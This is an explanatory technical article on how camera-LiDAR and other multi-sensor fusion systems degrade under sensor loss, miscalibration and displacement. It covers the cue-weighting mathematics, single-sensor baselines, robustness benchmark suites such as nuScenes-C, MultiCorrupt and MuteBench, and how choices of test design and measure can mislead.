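# How learned perception systems degrade when a sensor is lost, miscalibrated or moved

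## What sensor fusion is and how its inputs fail

Sensor fusion combines signals from several imperfect sensors into one estimate of the state of the world. A much-studied example is 3D object detection in cars. To plan a path, a car needs a list of the objects around it, each with a class (car, pedestrian, bicycle) and a box that gives its position, size and heading. The data come from cameras and LiDAR, which measures distance with laser pulses. Each kind of input is called a modality, and a neural network trained on labelled recordings usually combines them.

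Drones and robotic arms also depend on fusion (Gao, Ma and colleagues, 2023, *Benchmarking Robustness of AI-Enabled Multi-sensor Fusion Systems*). Activity trackers combine motion sensors worn on different parts of the body, radiology software combines several scans of one organ, and some speech recognisers combine sound with video of the lips. All of these systems can lose an input or receive a bad one, for example when a tracker's strap slips, a hospital skips a scan or a hand covers the speaker's mouth.

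### From two sensors to one map

Camera images are dense and record colour and texture, which helps identify objects. They are less useful for locating them, because a pixel gives an object's direction but not its distance. LiDAR measures the positions of points on the surfaces around the car. The resulting point cloud locates edges and faces accurately, but a distant object may return only a handful of points, which can be too few to tell a cyclist from a signpost.

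Many current systems convert camera and LiDAR inputs to a bird's-eye view (BEV), a grid map of the ground around the car as seen from above. Each cell holds a list of numbers, or features, that the network has computed about that patch of ground. *BEVFusion* (Liang, Xie et al., 2022) describes a system that builds one such map for each sensor type. An image network extracts features from six camera images that together cover the car's surroundings. The system then estimates the distance to each part of each image by choosing among a set of distance ranges. Direction and distance together give a point in space, so the system can place every image feature in a three-dimensional grid. It then flattens this grid by folding the height dimension into the feature list. The LiDAR side is simpler because the points already have positions. The system sorts them into small boxes or vertical columns,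 and a network turns these into features on the same flat grid.

Placing the image features requires one more piece of information, namely where each camera sits and which way it points. The extrinsic calibration supplies this: it is the stored rotation and translation that relate one sensor's coordinates to another's. A point with LiDAR coordinates p_LiDAR has the camera coordinates

p_cam = T · p_LiDAR

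where the matrix T holds the rotation and translation. Engineers measure T when they assemble the vehicle. If the stored T is wrong, image features land in the wrong cells, and the two maps disagree about where things are.

With both maps on one grid, the system of Liang and colleagues stacks the two feature lists in each cell, mixes them with a small filter whose weights are fixed after training, and rescales the result:

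F = f_static([F_camera, F_LiDAR]), and F_fused = σ(W · avg(F)) · F

Here avg takes the mean of each feature over the whole map, W is a learned matrix, and σ maps the result to between 0 and 1. The rescaling depends on the current input, so it can turn down features that aren't currently useful. But the filter has already mixed the two sensors' data by then, so the rescaling cannot simply switch one sensor off. Finally, the detection head predicts the boxes from the fused map.

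### How to read a detection score

The usual score for a detector is mean average precision (mAP), which runs from 0 to 100. Suppose a street holds four cars and the detector proposes five boxes. From most to least confident, the boxes are right, right, wrong, right and wrong. Precision is the share of boxes so far that are right. It is 1 when the detector finds the first car, 1 at the second and 3/4 at the third, which is the fourth box. The detector misses the fourth car, which counts as 0. The average precision for cars is therefore (1 + 1 + 0.75 + 0)/4, or about 69 on the scale of 100. mAP is the mean of the average precisions for each class, so if the same detector scored 31 on bicycles, its mAP over the two classes would be 50.

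A detection score depends on how closely a proposed box must match the real one. On KITTI, a public driving benchmark, Gao and colleagues required the overlap between the two boxes to exceed 70% of the volume they cover together. For a car 1.8 metres wide, a box of exactly the right size and heading fails once it sits about 32 centimetres to one side. The box then counts as a false alarm, and the real car counts as missed. With such a threshold, a small constant error can reduce the score to near zero, even where a box 40 centimetres out might still have been good enough for braking.

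Liang and colleagues measured what each sensor contributes on nuScenes, a public set of driving recordings from six cameras and one LiDAR, with ten object classes. They trained the camera stream alone, the LiDAR stream alone and then the two together, using three existing LiDAR detectors in turn.

| LiDAR detector used | Cameras only (mAP) | LiDAR only (mAP) | Both (mAP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointPillars | 22.9 | 35.1 | 53.5 |
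| CenterPoint | 27.1 | 57.1 | 64.2 |
| TransFusion-L | 22.7 | 64.9 | 67.9 |

Cameras add 18.4 points to the weakest LiDAR detector and only 3.0 to the strongest. How much a sensor contributes, and how much its failure hurts, therefore depends on what the rest of the system can already do. A system built on TransFusion-L could in principle keep nearly all of its score after losing its cameras, but it would inevitably lose much of that score without LiDAR, however well engineers had designed the fusion.

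### Where the signals meet

Designers can combine sensor signals as raw data, learned features or final decisions, and the choice affects what remains when an input is lost.

Early fusion combines raw sensor data. Gao and colleagues left it out of their tests because few learned systems use it in its pure form. A similar method is common in driving. The system projects each LiDAR point into the camera image, looks up the image features there and attaches them to the point. If the cameras fail, the system still has the points, but if the LiDAR fails, it has no points to attach image features to, so even six working cameras contribute nothing.

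Systems that combine learned features (deep fusion, in Gao and colleagues' terms) can have the same dependence. TransFusion, for example, proposes boxes from LiDAR features, then uses them to look up the matching parts of the images. Liang and colleagues built BEVFusion to remove this dependence by producing the camera map even when no laser points arrive. This makes a fallback possible but doesn't ensure that it works. When one map is empty, the layers that process the combined maps receive a combination of values unlike those they were trained on, and the architecture doesn't determine what output they will produce.

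Late fusion gives each sensor its own complete detector and merges the resulting lists of boxes in a last step. Either detector could work alone, but the combined system can still fail completely when one sensor is lost. Gao and colleagues removed one sensor from two late-fusion systems, the detector CLOCs and the object tracker DFMOT, and measured retention, the score under a fault divided by the score with all inputs intact. Retention was 0 for both systems, whichever sensor was missing. The merging step seems to have caused the failure, at least when the cameras were lost. When the researchers gave confident LiDAR detections their own path to the output, the retention of CLOCs without cameras rose by 0.94. Without LiDAR it stayed at 0, because the new path carried only LiDAR detections.

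Gao and colleagues also describe weak fusion, in which one sensor's output determines where the system searches the other's data. A typical design finds a car in the image, then searches for laser points only in the wedge of space covered by that part of the image. Without an image, the system has no wedge to search. The one weak-fusion system they tested also scored 0 when either sensor was missing.

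### The faults

Complete loss is only one way for an input to fail. Several of the others leave the sensor running and its data looking normal.

| Fault | Example | What reaches the fusion stage |
|---|---|---|
| Total loss | The LiDAR loses power | An empty point cloud |
| Partial loss | A vehicle's surface reflects few laser pulses | A point cloud with a hole where the vehicle stands |
| Frozen frame | Camera software keeps sending the last image it received | A sharp picture of a scene that has passed |
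| Added noise | Interference in transmission alters pixel values | A grainy image |
| Miscalibration | A workshop loads the calibration file of another vehicle | Normal data in the wrong place |
| Displacement | A knock turns a camera by two degrees | A normal image from an unplanned angle |
| Delay | LiDAR data arrive 0.3 seconds late | An accurate point cloud of the recent past |

Displacement and miscalibration often occur together, but they are different faults. Miscalibration means the stored description of a sensor no longer matches the sensor, which can happen even when nothing on the car has moved. Displacement means the sensor has moved. Gao and colleagues name vibration on rough roads and temperature changes as everyday causes. A displaced camera is also miscalibrated until someone measures its new position. Even with a correct T, its images come from a viewpoint that may be missing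 from the training data.

Researchers usually produce these faults by editing recorded data, and benchmark suites set the size of each fault. Gao and colleagues rotated the LiDAR by 0.5, 1 and 2 degrees and delayed one sensor by between 0.1 and 0.5 seconds. *Can BEV Perception Gracefully Degrade under Sensor Failures?* (Zhang, Wang and Zuo, 2026) combined rotations of up to 5 degrees with shifts in position of up to half a metre. A sensor that is rotated by 2 degrees misplaces an object 30 metres away by about a metre. A delay of 0.3 seconds misplaces a vehicle moving at 15 metres per second by 4.5 metres, but it doesn't misplace a parked vehicle if the car carrying the sensor is also stationary. A frozen frame acts like a delay that grows for as long as the fault lasts.

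Some sensor faults are reported to the system, and others are silent. If the LiDAR's software reports that no data have arrived, the car can switch to a detector that needs only cameras. The system can detect a silent fault only from the data. This is easy when a camera keeps sending the same image, because successive images from a moving car should never be identical. Miscalibration is much harder to detect because each sensor's data can pass every check on its own. The error is in the relation between the sensors, so the system has to compare their data to find it.

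Older engineering literature uses a confusingly similar term, "fail-silent", for components that either deliver their output or stop sending. Shelton and Koopman (2002) assume such components in *Using Architectural Properties to Model and Measure System-Wide Graceful Degradation*. Other components can detect when one stops sending, so this failure is close to an announced fault in the sense used here. Shelton and Koopman acknowledge that their assumption excludes components that send well-formed but false information. Frozen frames, miscalibration and unreported delays are all excluded for this reason.

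The last distinction concerns the error itself. Noise is random: it scatters measurements around the true value, and averaging reduces it. A bias is a constant error, and averaging leaves it as it was. For n independent measurements with bias b and random error of variance σ², the expected squared error of their average is

b² + σ²/n

A camera on a parked car locates a pedestrian 50 metres away with a random sideways error of 10 centimetres. Averaging 25 images reduces that error to 2 centimetres. If the camera has also turned by 1 degree, every image places the pedestrian 87 centimetres to one side, and so does the average. The standard rule for combining noisy measurements weights each signal by its reliability, defined as the inverse of its variance, 1/σ². Turning the camera doesn't change the variance, so this weighting gives no protection against a bias.

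### Graceful degradation

A system degrades gracefully if its performance falls no further than the lost information requires, and does not collapse. The term comes from fault-tolerant computing. *A Reliability Model for Gracefully Degrading and Standby-Sparing Systems* (Borgerson and Freitas, 1975) analysed what makes fault-tolerant computers crash. In 1976 David Marr, a founder of the computational study of vision, adopted graceful degradation as a principle for visual algorithms. He held that, wherever possible, poorer data should still deliver part of the answer, so that a rough two-dimensional description leads to a rough three-dimensional one.

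Graceful degradation only makes sense if a system can partly succeed. In *From Defects to Failures*, Parhami objects to an early definition of dependability as the probability that a system can operate when needed, because it fits only systems that are either fully working or totally failed. Shelton and Koopman use utility, the benefit a system provides, and count a system as gracefully degrading if failures of its parts reduce that utility gradually. In their example, a lift's drive controller normally takes instructions from a dispatcher about which floors have passengers waiting. Without the dispatcher, the lift stops at every floor, which is slow but still gets people where they are going.

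A fusion system that has lost a sensor is better judged against the single-sensor baseline, the score of a model trained and run on the surviving sensor alone. Gradual decline is too weak a standard, since a score can fall smoothly and still end far below that baseline. Zhang and colleagues tested a second system named BEVFusion, which a group at MIT developed separately from Liang's. On nuScenes it scored 66.9 mAP with all inputs and 0.0 without LiDAR, while a camera-only detector scored 32.6. About half of the fall was therefore due to losing the LiDAR. The other half was avoidable, because the cameras were still delivering usable images. Zhang and colleagues attribute the collapse partly to modality dominance, a trained system's heavy reliance on one of its inputs.

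The same system scored 56.2 mAP after losing all six cameras. This result is harder to judge because LiDAR-only detectors differ in how well they score. Compared with CenterPoint, which scored 56.3 in the same set of tests, the system lost no more than it had to. But TransFusion-L scored 64.9 from LiDAR alone in experiments by Liang and colleagues, and by that standard almost nine points of the loss were avoidable. The two papers trained their models differently, so the gap is only approximate. A fair comparison would need a LiDAR-only model with the same LiDAR network and training as the fused one.

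## How much accuracy a system should lose

For a simple measuring task, a short calculation gives the unavoidable loss of accuracy. Suppose two sensors, A and B, measure the distance to the same wall. Each sensor's errors average zero and are independent of the other's. The standard deviation of the errors is 10 centimetres for A and 20 centimetres for B. Researchers who study human perception call such signals "cues", and much of what follows comes from their work.

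### The best weights

The system combines the readings x_A and x_B in a weighted average:

x̂ = w · x_A + (1 − w) · x_B

The weights add up to 1, so the average is unbiased whenever both sensors are. With independent errors, its variance is

Var(x̂) = w²σ_A² + (1 − w)²σ_B²

A larger w lets in more of A's noise and less of B's. The variance is lowest where its derivative with respect to w is zero:

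2wσ_A² − 2(1 − w)σ_B² = 0, so w = σ_B² / (σ_A² + σ_B²)

In terms of reliability, r = 1/σ², this weight is r_A / (r_A + r_B), and putting it back into the variance gives 1/(r_A + r_B). Landy, Banks and Knill (2011), in *Ideal-Observer Models of Cue Integration*, state the rule for any number of independent cues:

w_i = r_i / (r_1 + … + r_n), and Var(x̂) = 1 / (r_1 + … + r_n)

This is inverse-variance weighting. Each cue's weight is its share of the total reliability, and the combined estimate's reliability is the sum of the cues' reliabilities. If the noise is Gaussian, no other unbiased method has a lower variance. For other kinds of noise, it is still the best weighted average, though a nonlinear method may do better. Landy and colleagues cite several experiments in which people came close to following this rule.

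In the example, A has a reliability of 1 and B of 0.25. The weights are therefore 0.8 and 0.2, the combined variance is 1/1.25 = 0.8, and the combined error is √0.8, or 0.89. (From here on, "error" means the square root of the expected squared error. For an unbiased estimate this is the standard deviation.)

The combined estimate is never worse than the best single cue, but only if the weights are right. A plain average of A and B has an error of 1.12, so adding B this way does more harm than good. The weights don't have to be exact, however. The variance for any w is

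Var(x̂) = 0.8 + 5(w − 0.8)²

and the error stays below A's own for every w between 0.6 and 1. *ENGRAM* (2026), a paper on neural networks that model video, makes the general point that wrong but fixed weights leave the estimate unbiased and merely cost some precision.

Training can find good weights without anyone supplying the variances. Jordan, Petrovici and colleagues (2020), in *Conductance-based dendrites perform reliability-weighted opinion pooling*, trained a small simulated network of neurons to judge whether a grating was horizontal or vertical from a visual signal and a much noisier tactile one. After training, its error was close to that of the optimal rule. Weighting the two signals equally gave significantly higher error, as did giving the network only one of them.

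Even with the best weights, adding B cuts the error by only 11%, from 1 to 0.89. Scarfe (2022), in *Experimentally disambiguating models of sensory cue integration*, points out that the gain is largest when two cues are equally reliable and shrinks quickly as they become unequal. The gain is 29% for equal cues and would be only 5% if B were three times as noisy as A. A system that ignored B would therefore look nearly as good as one that used it perfectly, as long as both sensors worked.

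### Losing a sensor

If B fails and the system is told, it can put all its weight on A, and the error rises from 0.89 to 1. If A fails, the error rises to 2. In general, losing cue i multiplies the error by

1 / √(1 − w_i)

which is 1.12 for B and 2.24 for A. Both are graceful degradation, because in each case the system makes the best use of what remains. This is why a fixed limit on the fall makes a poor test. A rule that the error may grow by no more than 20% would fail a perfect system that had lost A. It would also pass a system that had lost B and was needlessly adding noise to A's readings.

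These figures assume that the weights change after the loss. When A disappears, B's weight has to rise from 0.2 to 1. If the fault is silent, nothing triggers the change. Suppose the true distance is 10, and A has died in such a way that it reports 0. B still reports about 10. With fixed weights the system computes

0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 10 = 2

The system still receives a reading that is typically out by 2, but its estimate is out by 8 because the zero is averaged in as if it were a measurement of a wall at distance zero. The fixed filter in Liang and colleagues' BEVFusion can have a similar effect when an empty LiDAR map enters it as zeros. Later layers might learn to compensate, but training is unlikely to teach them this if no example lacked LiDAR data.

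A dead sensor's error also depends on the scene. If the wall is at distance 0, the stuck reading is exactly right, and the combined estimate is better than it was before the fault. The combined estimate is worse than B alone only when the true distance is more than 2.45 from the stuck value.

Fixed weights also go wrong when a sensor becomes noisier without failing outright. Suppose fog raises A's error from 1 to 4. The correct weights would now be 0.2 for A and 0.8 for B, with a combined error of 1.79, so A would still be worth including. With the old weights the error is 3.22, much worse than using B alone. Reweighting corrects this fault by changing how much each cue counts without changing how its readings are interpreted.

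### When a shift does more harm than a loss

Inverse-variance weighting doesn't account for bias. If a knock makes all of sensor A's readings too high by d, A keeps its weight of 0.8 and the combined estimate gains a bias of 0.8d. Scarfe observes that there is no reason to expect the most reliable cue to be the least biased, and that combining biased cues can make an estimate more precise but less accurate.

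For small shifts it is still better to keep A than to drop it. The combined estimate becomes worse than B alone when its squared bias plus its variance exceeds B's variance:

w_A²d² + σ_A²σ_B² / (σ_A² + σ_B²) > σ_B²

Moving the second term to the right leaves σ_B⁴ / (σ_A² + σ_B²) on that side. Since w_A² equals σ_B⁴ / (σ_A² + σ_B²)², dividing by it gives

d² > σ_A² + σ_B², or d > √(σ_A² + σ_B²)

In the example the threshold is √5, or 2.24. At that point the bias is 1.79 and the combined error is exactly 2, the same as B's. The formula is symmetrical, so a shift in B makes the combination worse than A alone at the same threshold. The combined errors below are very different, though, depending on whether A or B has shifted.

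| Shift | Error if A has shifted | Error if B has shifted |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| 1 | 1.20 | 0.92 |
| 2.24 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 4.10 | 1.34 |
| 10 | 8.05 | 2.19 |
| Shifted sensor removed | 2.00 | 1.00 |

Losing the trusted sensor raises the error from 0.89 to at most 2, whereas a shift in that sensor can raise the error without limit. If the unit is decimetres, the threshold is 22 centimetres, and a sensor that has turned by only 0.43 degrees misplaces an object 30 metres away by that much. The smallest rotation that Gao and colleagues tested was 0.5 degrees.

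When both sensors are healthy, their errors are independent, so the difference between their readings has a variance of σ_A² + σ_B². The shift therefore starts to do more harm than a loss when it reaches one standard deviation of this difference. With Gaussian noise, healthy sensors differ by more than that in about 32% of readings, compared with 52% after a shift of exactly this size. A single pair of readings is thus weak evidence of a harmful shift, but a constant shift shows up clearly in the average of many pairs.

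Even a clear disagreement between two sensors doesn't show which one has moved. *Internal biases are linked to disrupted cue combination in children and adults* (Negen, Slater and colleagues, 2022) describes the same problem in people. Someone who hears an object at 10 degrees and sees it at 15 has a relative bias of 5 degrees between the two senses. The object could be at 10, at 15 or somewhere else, and the person can't tell which from those two cues alone.

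How much accuracy a system can recover depends on what its engineers know about the shift. Suppose A has moved by 2.24, and they know the size of the shift but not its direction. A's expected squared error is then 1 + 5 = 6. Treating this as A's variance gives weights of 0.4 and 0.6 and a combined error of 1.55, which is better than keeping the old weights or removing A. If they also know the direction, they can subtract the shift from every reading, and the error returns to 0.89. This correction, called recalibration, changes the mapping from a cue to the quantity it measures, and it can remove a bias whose effect reweighting can only limit.

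### Many weak sensors

The example so far has one good sensor and one poor one. A system could instead rely on many poor ones. Ten independent sensors with an error of 3 each have a combined error of 3/√10 = 0.95, slightly lower than sensor A's. Losing any one of them raises the error only to 1.00, because each has just a tenth of the weight.

This protection weakens if the errors are correlated, meaning that the cues tend to be wrong in the same direction at the same time. Several cameras behind one wet windscreen are a likely case. If every pair of cues has a correlation of ρ, each cue's error splits into a shared part with variance ρσ² and a private part with variance (1 − ρ)σ². Averaging n cues reduces only the private part:

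Var(x̂) = ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/n

*Designing Independent Variation* (2026), a paper on price experiments, confirms that the plain average is still the best combination in this case. With a correlation of 0.3, ten cues have a combined error of 1.82, and losing one raises it to 1.84.

| Number of cues | Error if independent | Error if correlation is 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 2 | 2.12 | 2.42 |
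| 5 | 1.34 | 1.99 |
| 9 | 1.00 | 1.84 |
| 10 | 0.95 | 1.82 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 1.64 |

Most of the benefit comes from the first few cues. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones. For equal correlations, *ENGRAM* gives that number as

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

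which approaches 1/ρ as n grows. Ten cues with a correlation of 0.3 are worth 2.7 independent ones, and no number of them is ever worth more than 3.3.

Disabling one cue at a time would make this system look extremely robust, because each loss raises the error by only about 1%, mostly because each cue was adding little. A fault that affects all the cues together is far more serious. If one of the ten shifts by 3, the average shifts by only 0.3, and the combined error rises from 1.82 to 1.85. If all ten shift by 3, perhaps because they share a mounting that has bent, the average also shifts by 3 and the error rises to 3.51. Likewise, an error in a LiDAR's stored calibration affects all of the hundred points it may return from a parked van.

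Correlation also changes the best weights when the sensors are unequal. Landy and colleagues note that for Gaussian errors the best estimate is still a weighted average, but the weights have to take account of the covariance. If the errors of A and B have a correlation of 0.5, the best weights are 1 and 0. B then contributes nothing even when it is working normally, so losing it would not increase the error. A designer who wrongly assumed independence and kept the weights at 0.8 and 0.2 would get an error of 1.06, slightly worse than using A alone.

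### Where the formula stops

The formula applies when every sensor measures the same quantity. Ghosh and Butler (2026), in *Normative and neural network models of multisensory integration*, point out that it assumes the cues come from a common source. If the LiDAR reading comes from a cyclist and the camera reading from the car behind, the average describes neither object. Landy and colleagues give a similar example of a large conflict, in which one visual cue suggests that a surface faces the viewer directly and another suggests that it slants away by 60 degrees. If the two cues are about equally reliable, a weighted average gives roughly 30 degrees, which is far from both.

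Sensors may also supply different information, in which case losing one can cost far more than its apparent reliability suggests. Landy and colleagues describe two cues to the depth of an object, meaning how far its near side stands out from its far side. One is motion in the image and the other is disparity, the difference between the two eyes' views. For a given amount of motion, the depth is proportional to the viewing distance D. For a given disparity, it is roughly proportional to D². In simplified units, suppose the motion signal is 0.1 and the disparity signal 0.05. Then

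depth = 0.1 × D and depth = 0.05 × D²

Both equations hold only if the distance D is 2 and the depth is 0.2. Without disparity, the motion signal fits a depth of 0.1 at distance 1 just as well as a depth of 0.3 at distance 3. Losing disparity therefore leaves the depth undetermined, not just noisier, unless the system can get the distance from another source. The same is partly true of cameras and LiDAR. If the camera is lost, LiDAR can't detect the colour of a traffic light, however accurately it locates the lamp.

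The formula fits object detection even less well. A detector has to decide how many objects there are, what they are and where they are, and missing a pedestrian altogether can't be treated as measurement noise. The detection score also doesn't depend simply on the size of the error, as the 32-centimetre limit for a car's box on KITTI shows. Suppose that A and B measure the box's sideways position in decimetres with Gaussian noise, and that A has shifted by 22 centimetres. The fused estimate and B alone then have the same error, 20 centimetres, but 94% of the fused boxes would fall within the limit, compared with 89% of B's. If the shift grew to 45 centimetres, the fused figure would drop to about 33%. A threshold calculated from variances therefore can't be used to predict where a detection score will start to get worse.

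When A is lost, the best achievable error is still that of B alone, which an engineer can measure without a formula by training a model on B's data. This is the reasoning behind the single-sensor baseline. A fusion system that still receives B's data could in principle contain that model and switch to it, so if the system scores lower than the model, the missing information can't explain the difference. For a system with three or more sensors, the equivalent comparison is with a model trained on all the surviving sensors.

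The baseline also replaces the threshold for a harmful shift. If a fusion system with a displaced LiDAR scores below a camera-only model, it would be more accurate if it ignored the LiDAR, however its errors are distributed.

*Correctly establishing evidence for cue combination via gains in sensory precision* describes a related test for cue combination, in which perception researchers compare people's precision with two cues to their precision with either cue alone. The choice of single cue matters because the plain average of A and B has an error of 1.12, which is better than B's 2 but worse than A's 1. To show that fusion helps, a system with all its sensors must beat its best single sensor. After a fault, the fair comparison is with the remaining sensors.

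Unlike the formula, a baseline depends on the quality of its model. It shows that a certain score is possible with the surviving sensor, but a better model might score higher. A poorly trained baseline sets the standard too low and can make a badly designed fusion system appear to degrade gracefully. A fusion system can also beat a well-trained baseline, for instance if training with LiDAR helped its camera network estimate distance better than training on images alone would have.

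## How to design a sensor-failure test

In a sensor-failure test, the tester runs a trained system on recordings with a deliberate fault and compares its score with its score on the intact recordings and with the single-sensor baseline. Much of the result depends on choices the tester makes beforehand, starting with which faults to test.

### Building the faults

A useful list of faults to test starts with what goes wrong on real vehicles. *Benchmarking the Robustness of LiDAR-Camera Fusion for 3D Object Detection* (Yu et al., 2022) takes this approach in nuScenes-R, a suite of faults for the nuScenes recordings, and traces each fault to a cause. Damage leaves the LiDAR with no points, a black car in the rain reflects too little laser light to register, a loose mounting misaligns a camera, and limited cable bandwidth delays frames. How often a fault occurs also matters. *Benchmarking Robustness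 of 3D Object Detection to Common Corruptions in Autonomous Driving* (Dong, Kang et al., 2023) reports that the sensors used to record ONCE, another driving dataset, needed recalibration almost every day.

The tester should inject each fault into the raw images and point clouds, before any network extracts features from them. Blanking out part of a feature map is easier but doesn't reproduce the same fault, because each image feature depends on a wide area of pixels, and mud on a lens therefore also changes features outside the patch it covers. For miscalibration, the tester alters the stored calibration matrix T instead. The labels stay the same in every case because the fault doesn't change where the objects are.

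Each fault needs several severities, from slight to total, and ideally only one quantity should change between them. *MultiCorrupt* (Beemelmanns, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) changes two at once when it misaligns the sensors. Its three levels are rotations of 1, 2 and 3 degrees, with probabilities of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. If the score falls from one level to the next, the cause could be the larger angle or the larger share of misaligned data. For weather, the severity also has to match across sensors, so Gao and colleagues set the same rainfall in their camera and LiDAR simulations.

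The next choice is which sensors fail. With n sensors, there are 2ⁿ − 1 combinations in which at least one still works. A camera, a LiDAR and a radar give 7, which is manageable. Six cameras and a LiDAR give 127, and testing several faults at five severities makes full coverage impractical. A reasonable shortcut is to test every combination of modalities, the failure of each device on its own, and the joint failure of each group of devices that shares a power supply, a computer or a mounting.

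Many faults have a random part, such as where mud lands or which frames freeze. A single run may happen to hide the only cyclist in a recording, so the tester should repeat the test with different random draws and report the spread of the results. Every system being compared should get the same draws. *MuteBench* (Zheng, Kan and colleagues, 2026), a test suite for medical signals, does this by computing each fault from a random seed and the sample number.

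Finally, the tester trains a baseline for each set of remaining sensors. For each fault, the tester reports the clean score, the score under the fault and the baseline's score side by side.

### What the driving suites leave out

The three best-known suites for camera-LiDAR detection all start from nuScenes, but they test rather different things.

| Suite | Faults | Severities | Greatest loss of LiDAR data | Main omissions |
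|---|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes-R | 7 | Vary by fault | All points | Weather, added noise, several faults at once |
| nuScenes-C | 27 | 5 | All but a 90-degree wedge | Complete loss of either sensor, darkness |
| MultiCorrupt | 10 | 3 | All but 4 of 32 laser beams, or all but 10% of points | Complete loss of LiDAR |

Yu and colleagues simulated dirty lenses by spraying mud on transparent film, photographing it against a white background, and pasting the spots onto nuScenes images. Their toolkit simulates other faults with simpler edits. It deletes LiDAR points outside a chosen angle, deletes all the points on about half of the objects, removes cameras, repeats old frames, or rotates each camera separately by up to 5 degrees, but it never combines two of these faults.

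Dong and colleagues built a much broader suite, with 27 faults at five severities, making 135 versions of the data. The faults include four kinds of weather, several kinds of noise, blurred or distorted objects, and errors in the car's estimate of its own motion. To simulate rain, snow and fog, the suite alters the LiDAR points with physical models and the pictures with standard image effects. However, no fault removes a sensor completely. They also built KITTI-C from KITTI, with only 24 of the faults, because some require timing and position data that KITTI lacks.

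MultiCorrupt drops each of the six cameras independently, with a probability of at most 0.6. Even at that maximum, all six are missing in only about 5% of frames, and the score mostly measures driving with two or three cameras.

Newer work fills some of these gaps. *What Really Matters for Robust Multi-Sensor HD Map Construction?* (2025) applies 13 combinations of camera and LiDAR faults, singly and together, to systems that draw detailed road maps. *SB-BEVFusion* (2026) tests five of MultiCorrupt's ten faults plus complete sensor loss. An average over those five faults can't be compared with an average over all ten, and this problem is common. For example, Dong and colleagues report an average of 71.9 for the detector Focals Conv over the 24 faults of KITTI-C. *Repair Before You Fuse* (Thai, Ly and colleagues, 2026) reports 73.7 for its own run of the same detector over 20 faults, with almost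 the same clean score.

Even tests that share a suite name can differ. *Improving Batch Normalization with TTA for Robust Object Detection in Self-Driving* (2024) describes a "NuScenes-C" with six faults at three severities. Zhang and colleagues list night among their nuScenes-C conditions, but Dong and colleagues' suite doesn't include it. Thai and colleagues handle this well by treating published scores as background and rerunning each detector themselves, with the same trained weights, samples and faults before and after their modification.

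### A suite for clinical signals

Outside driving, the usual fault is a missing signal, as when an electrode comes off or a patient's movement spoils a few seconds of data. In MuteBench, Zheng and colleagues simulate both faults by either removing whole channels, such as one of the 12 leads of an electrocardiogram (ECG), or cutting out blocks of time within each channel, at rates of 20% and 50%. They applied these faults to nine datasets, including sleep recordings, intensive-care records and data from wearable sensors. With six fusion models and three random seeds, the tests came to 810 runs.

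An important limit of the design is that the same rate and kind of missing data appear in training and testing. This suits a hospital whose records are always incomplete, but it doesn't show what happens when a reliable sensor fails for the first time. One smaller experiment comes closer to showing this, because the researchers trained models on one ECG dataset, fitted a new output layer to complete data from another, and removed signals only in the final test. The main suite also keeps at least one input in every sample, and for some intensive-care data it removes features that other networks have already extracted, so it tests only the fusion stage there.

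*MissBench* (2026) tests emotion recognition from language, video and sound, and drops some modalities more often than others. This is more realistic than equal rates, since a camera may lose sight of a face far more often than a microphone loses the voice. *Reliable Virtual Sensing* (2026) tests systems that estimate one quantity from sensors that measure others. It includes ten kinds of fault, but disturbs only one sensor at a time and at one fixed strength.

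### Five measures, one detector

The result of a sensor-failure test can depend heavily on the choice of measure. For example, a hypothetical detector with two sensors, A and B, scores 70 mAP with both, 20 without A and 60 without B. A model trained on B alone scores 35, and a model trained on A alone scores 62.

Let S(X) be the detector's score when only the sensors in the set X work, and let b(X) be the baseline for that set. The two measures for a single fault are then

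retention = S(X) / S(all)

gap to the baseline = b(X) − S(X)

| | A lost | B lost |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 20 | 60 |
| Retention | 0.29 | 0.86 |
| Baseline | 35 | 62 |
| Gap to the baseline | 15 | 2 |

When A fails, the detector loses 50 points. Even a detector that switched perfectly to the B-only model would lose 35 points and retain only 0.50, so the fusion is responsible for the other 15. Retention alone doesn't separate these two losses, which makes the design look like a near-total failure. When B fails, the detector loses 10 points, of which only 2 were avoidable.

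The average over the K combinations of working sensors is

average = (1/K) · Σ S(X)

which here gives (70 + 60 + 20)/3 = 50. A detector that switched to the right baseline each time would average 55.7. The difference looks modest, and nothing in the figure of 50 reveals that one of the three scores is 20. Weighting the combinations by how often they occur hides the problem even better. If B is missing 0.9% of the time and A 0.1%, the weighted average is 69.9. That is a fair summary of a year's driving, but a poor guide to the hours without A.

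The worst case, min S(X), is 20. A collapse is much harder to hide in this figure, but the figure alone doesn't show whether a better design could have avoided the collapse. The figure also depends on how harsh the tester's list of conditions is.

For a fault that grows gradually, testers can plot the score against a severity s that runs from 0 to 1 and take the area under the curve:

area = ∫₀¹ S(s) ds

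Suppose A loses 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100% of its data, and the detector scores 70, 68, 64, 50 and 20. Joining the points with straight lines gives an area of 56.8, or 81% of the clean score. This makes the detector look robust, even though its score still falls to 20 when A is gone. The curve is more useful than its area because it shows where the score drops below the B-only baseline of 35. This happens when about 88% of A's data are missing, and beyond that point using B alone would work better.

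The driving suites mostly report versions of retention. MultiCorrupt's "resistance ability" is retention averaged over severities and faults, and the "relative corruption error" of Dong and colleagues is one minus retention. Beemelmanns and colleagues also compare each detector with BEVFusion under the same fault, but a detector can outperform BEVFusion and still do worse than a camera-only model. Yu and colleagues endorse the single-sensor baseline as the standard, but their main figure is also retention.

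### Ways to get a misleading result

Testers often replace a missing input with zeros, but a zero can also be a valid measurement. In an ECG, a run of zeros is a flat line. In a list of LiDAR points, a row of zeros is a point at the sensor's own position, and a thousand such rows put a dense object there. With images, the effect depends on when the zeros are inserted. Preprocessing usually subtracts the average brightness, which turns a black image into strongly negative numbers, so zeros inserted after that step represent a plain grey image. When a real camera fails, the software may send no image at all and leave the detector waiting for input. MuteBench fills missing channels with zeros but also supplies a record of which channels are present, so a model that uses the record doesn't have to infer which ones are missing.

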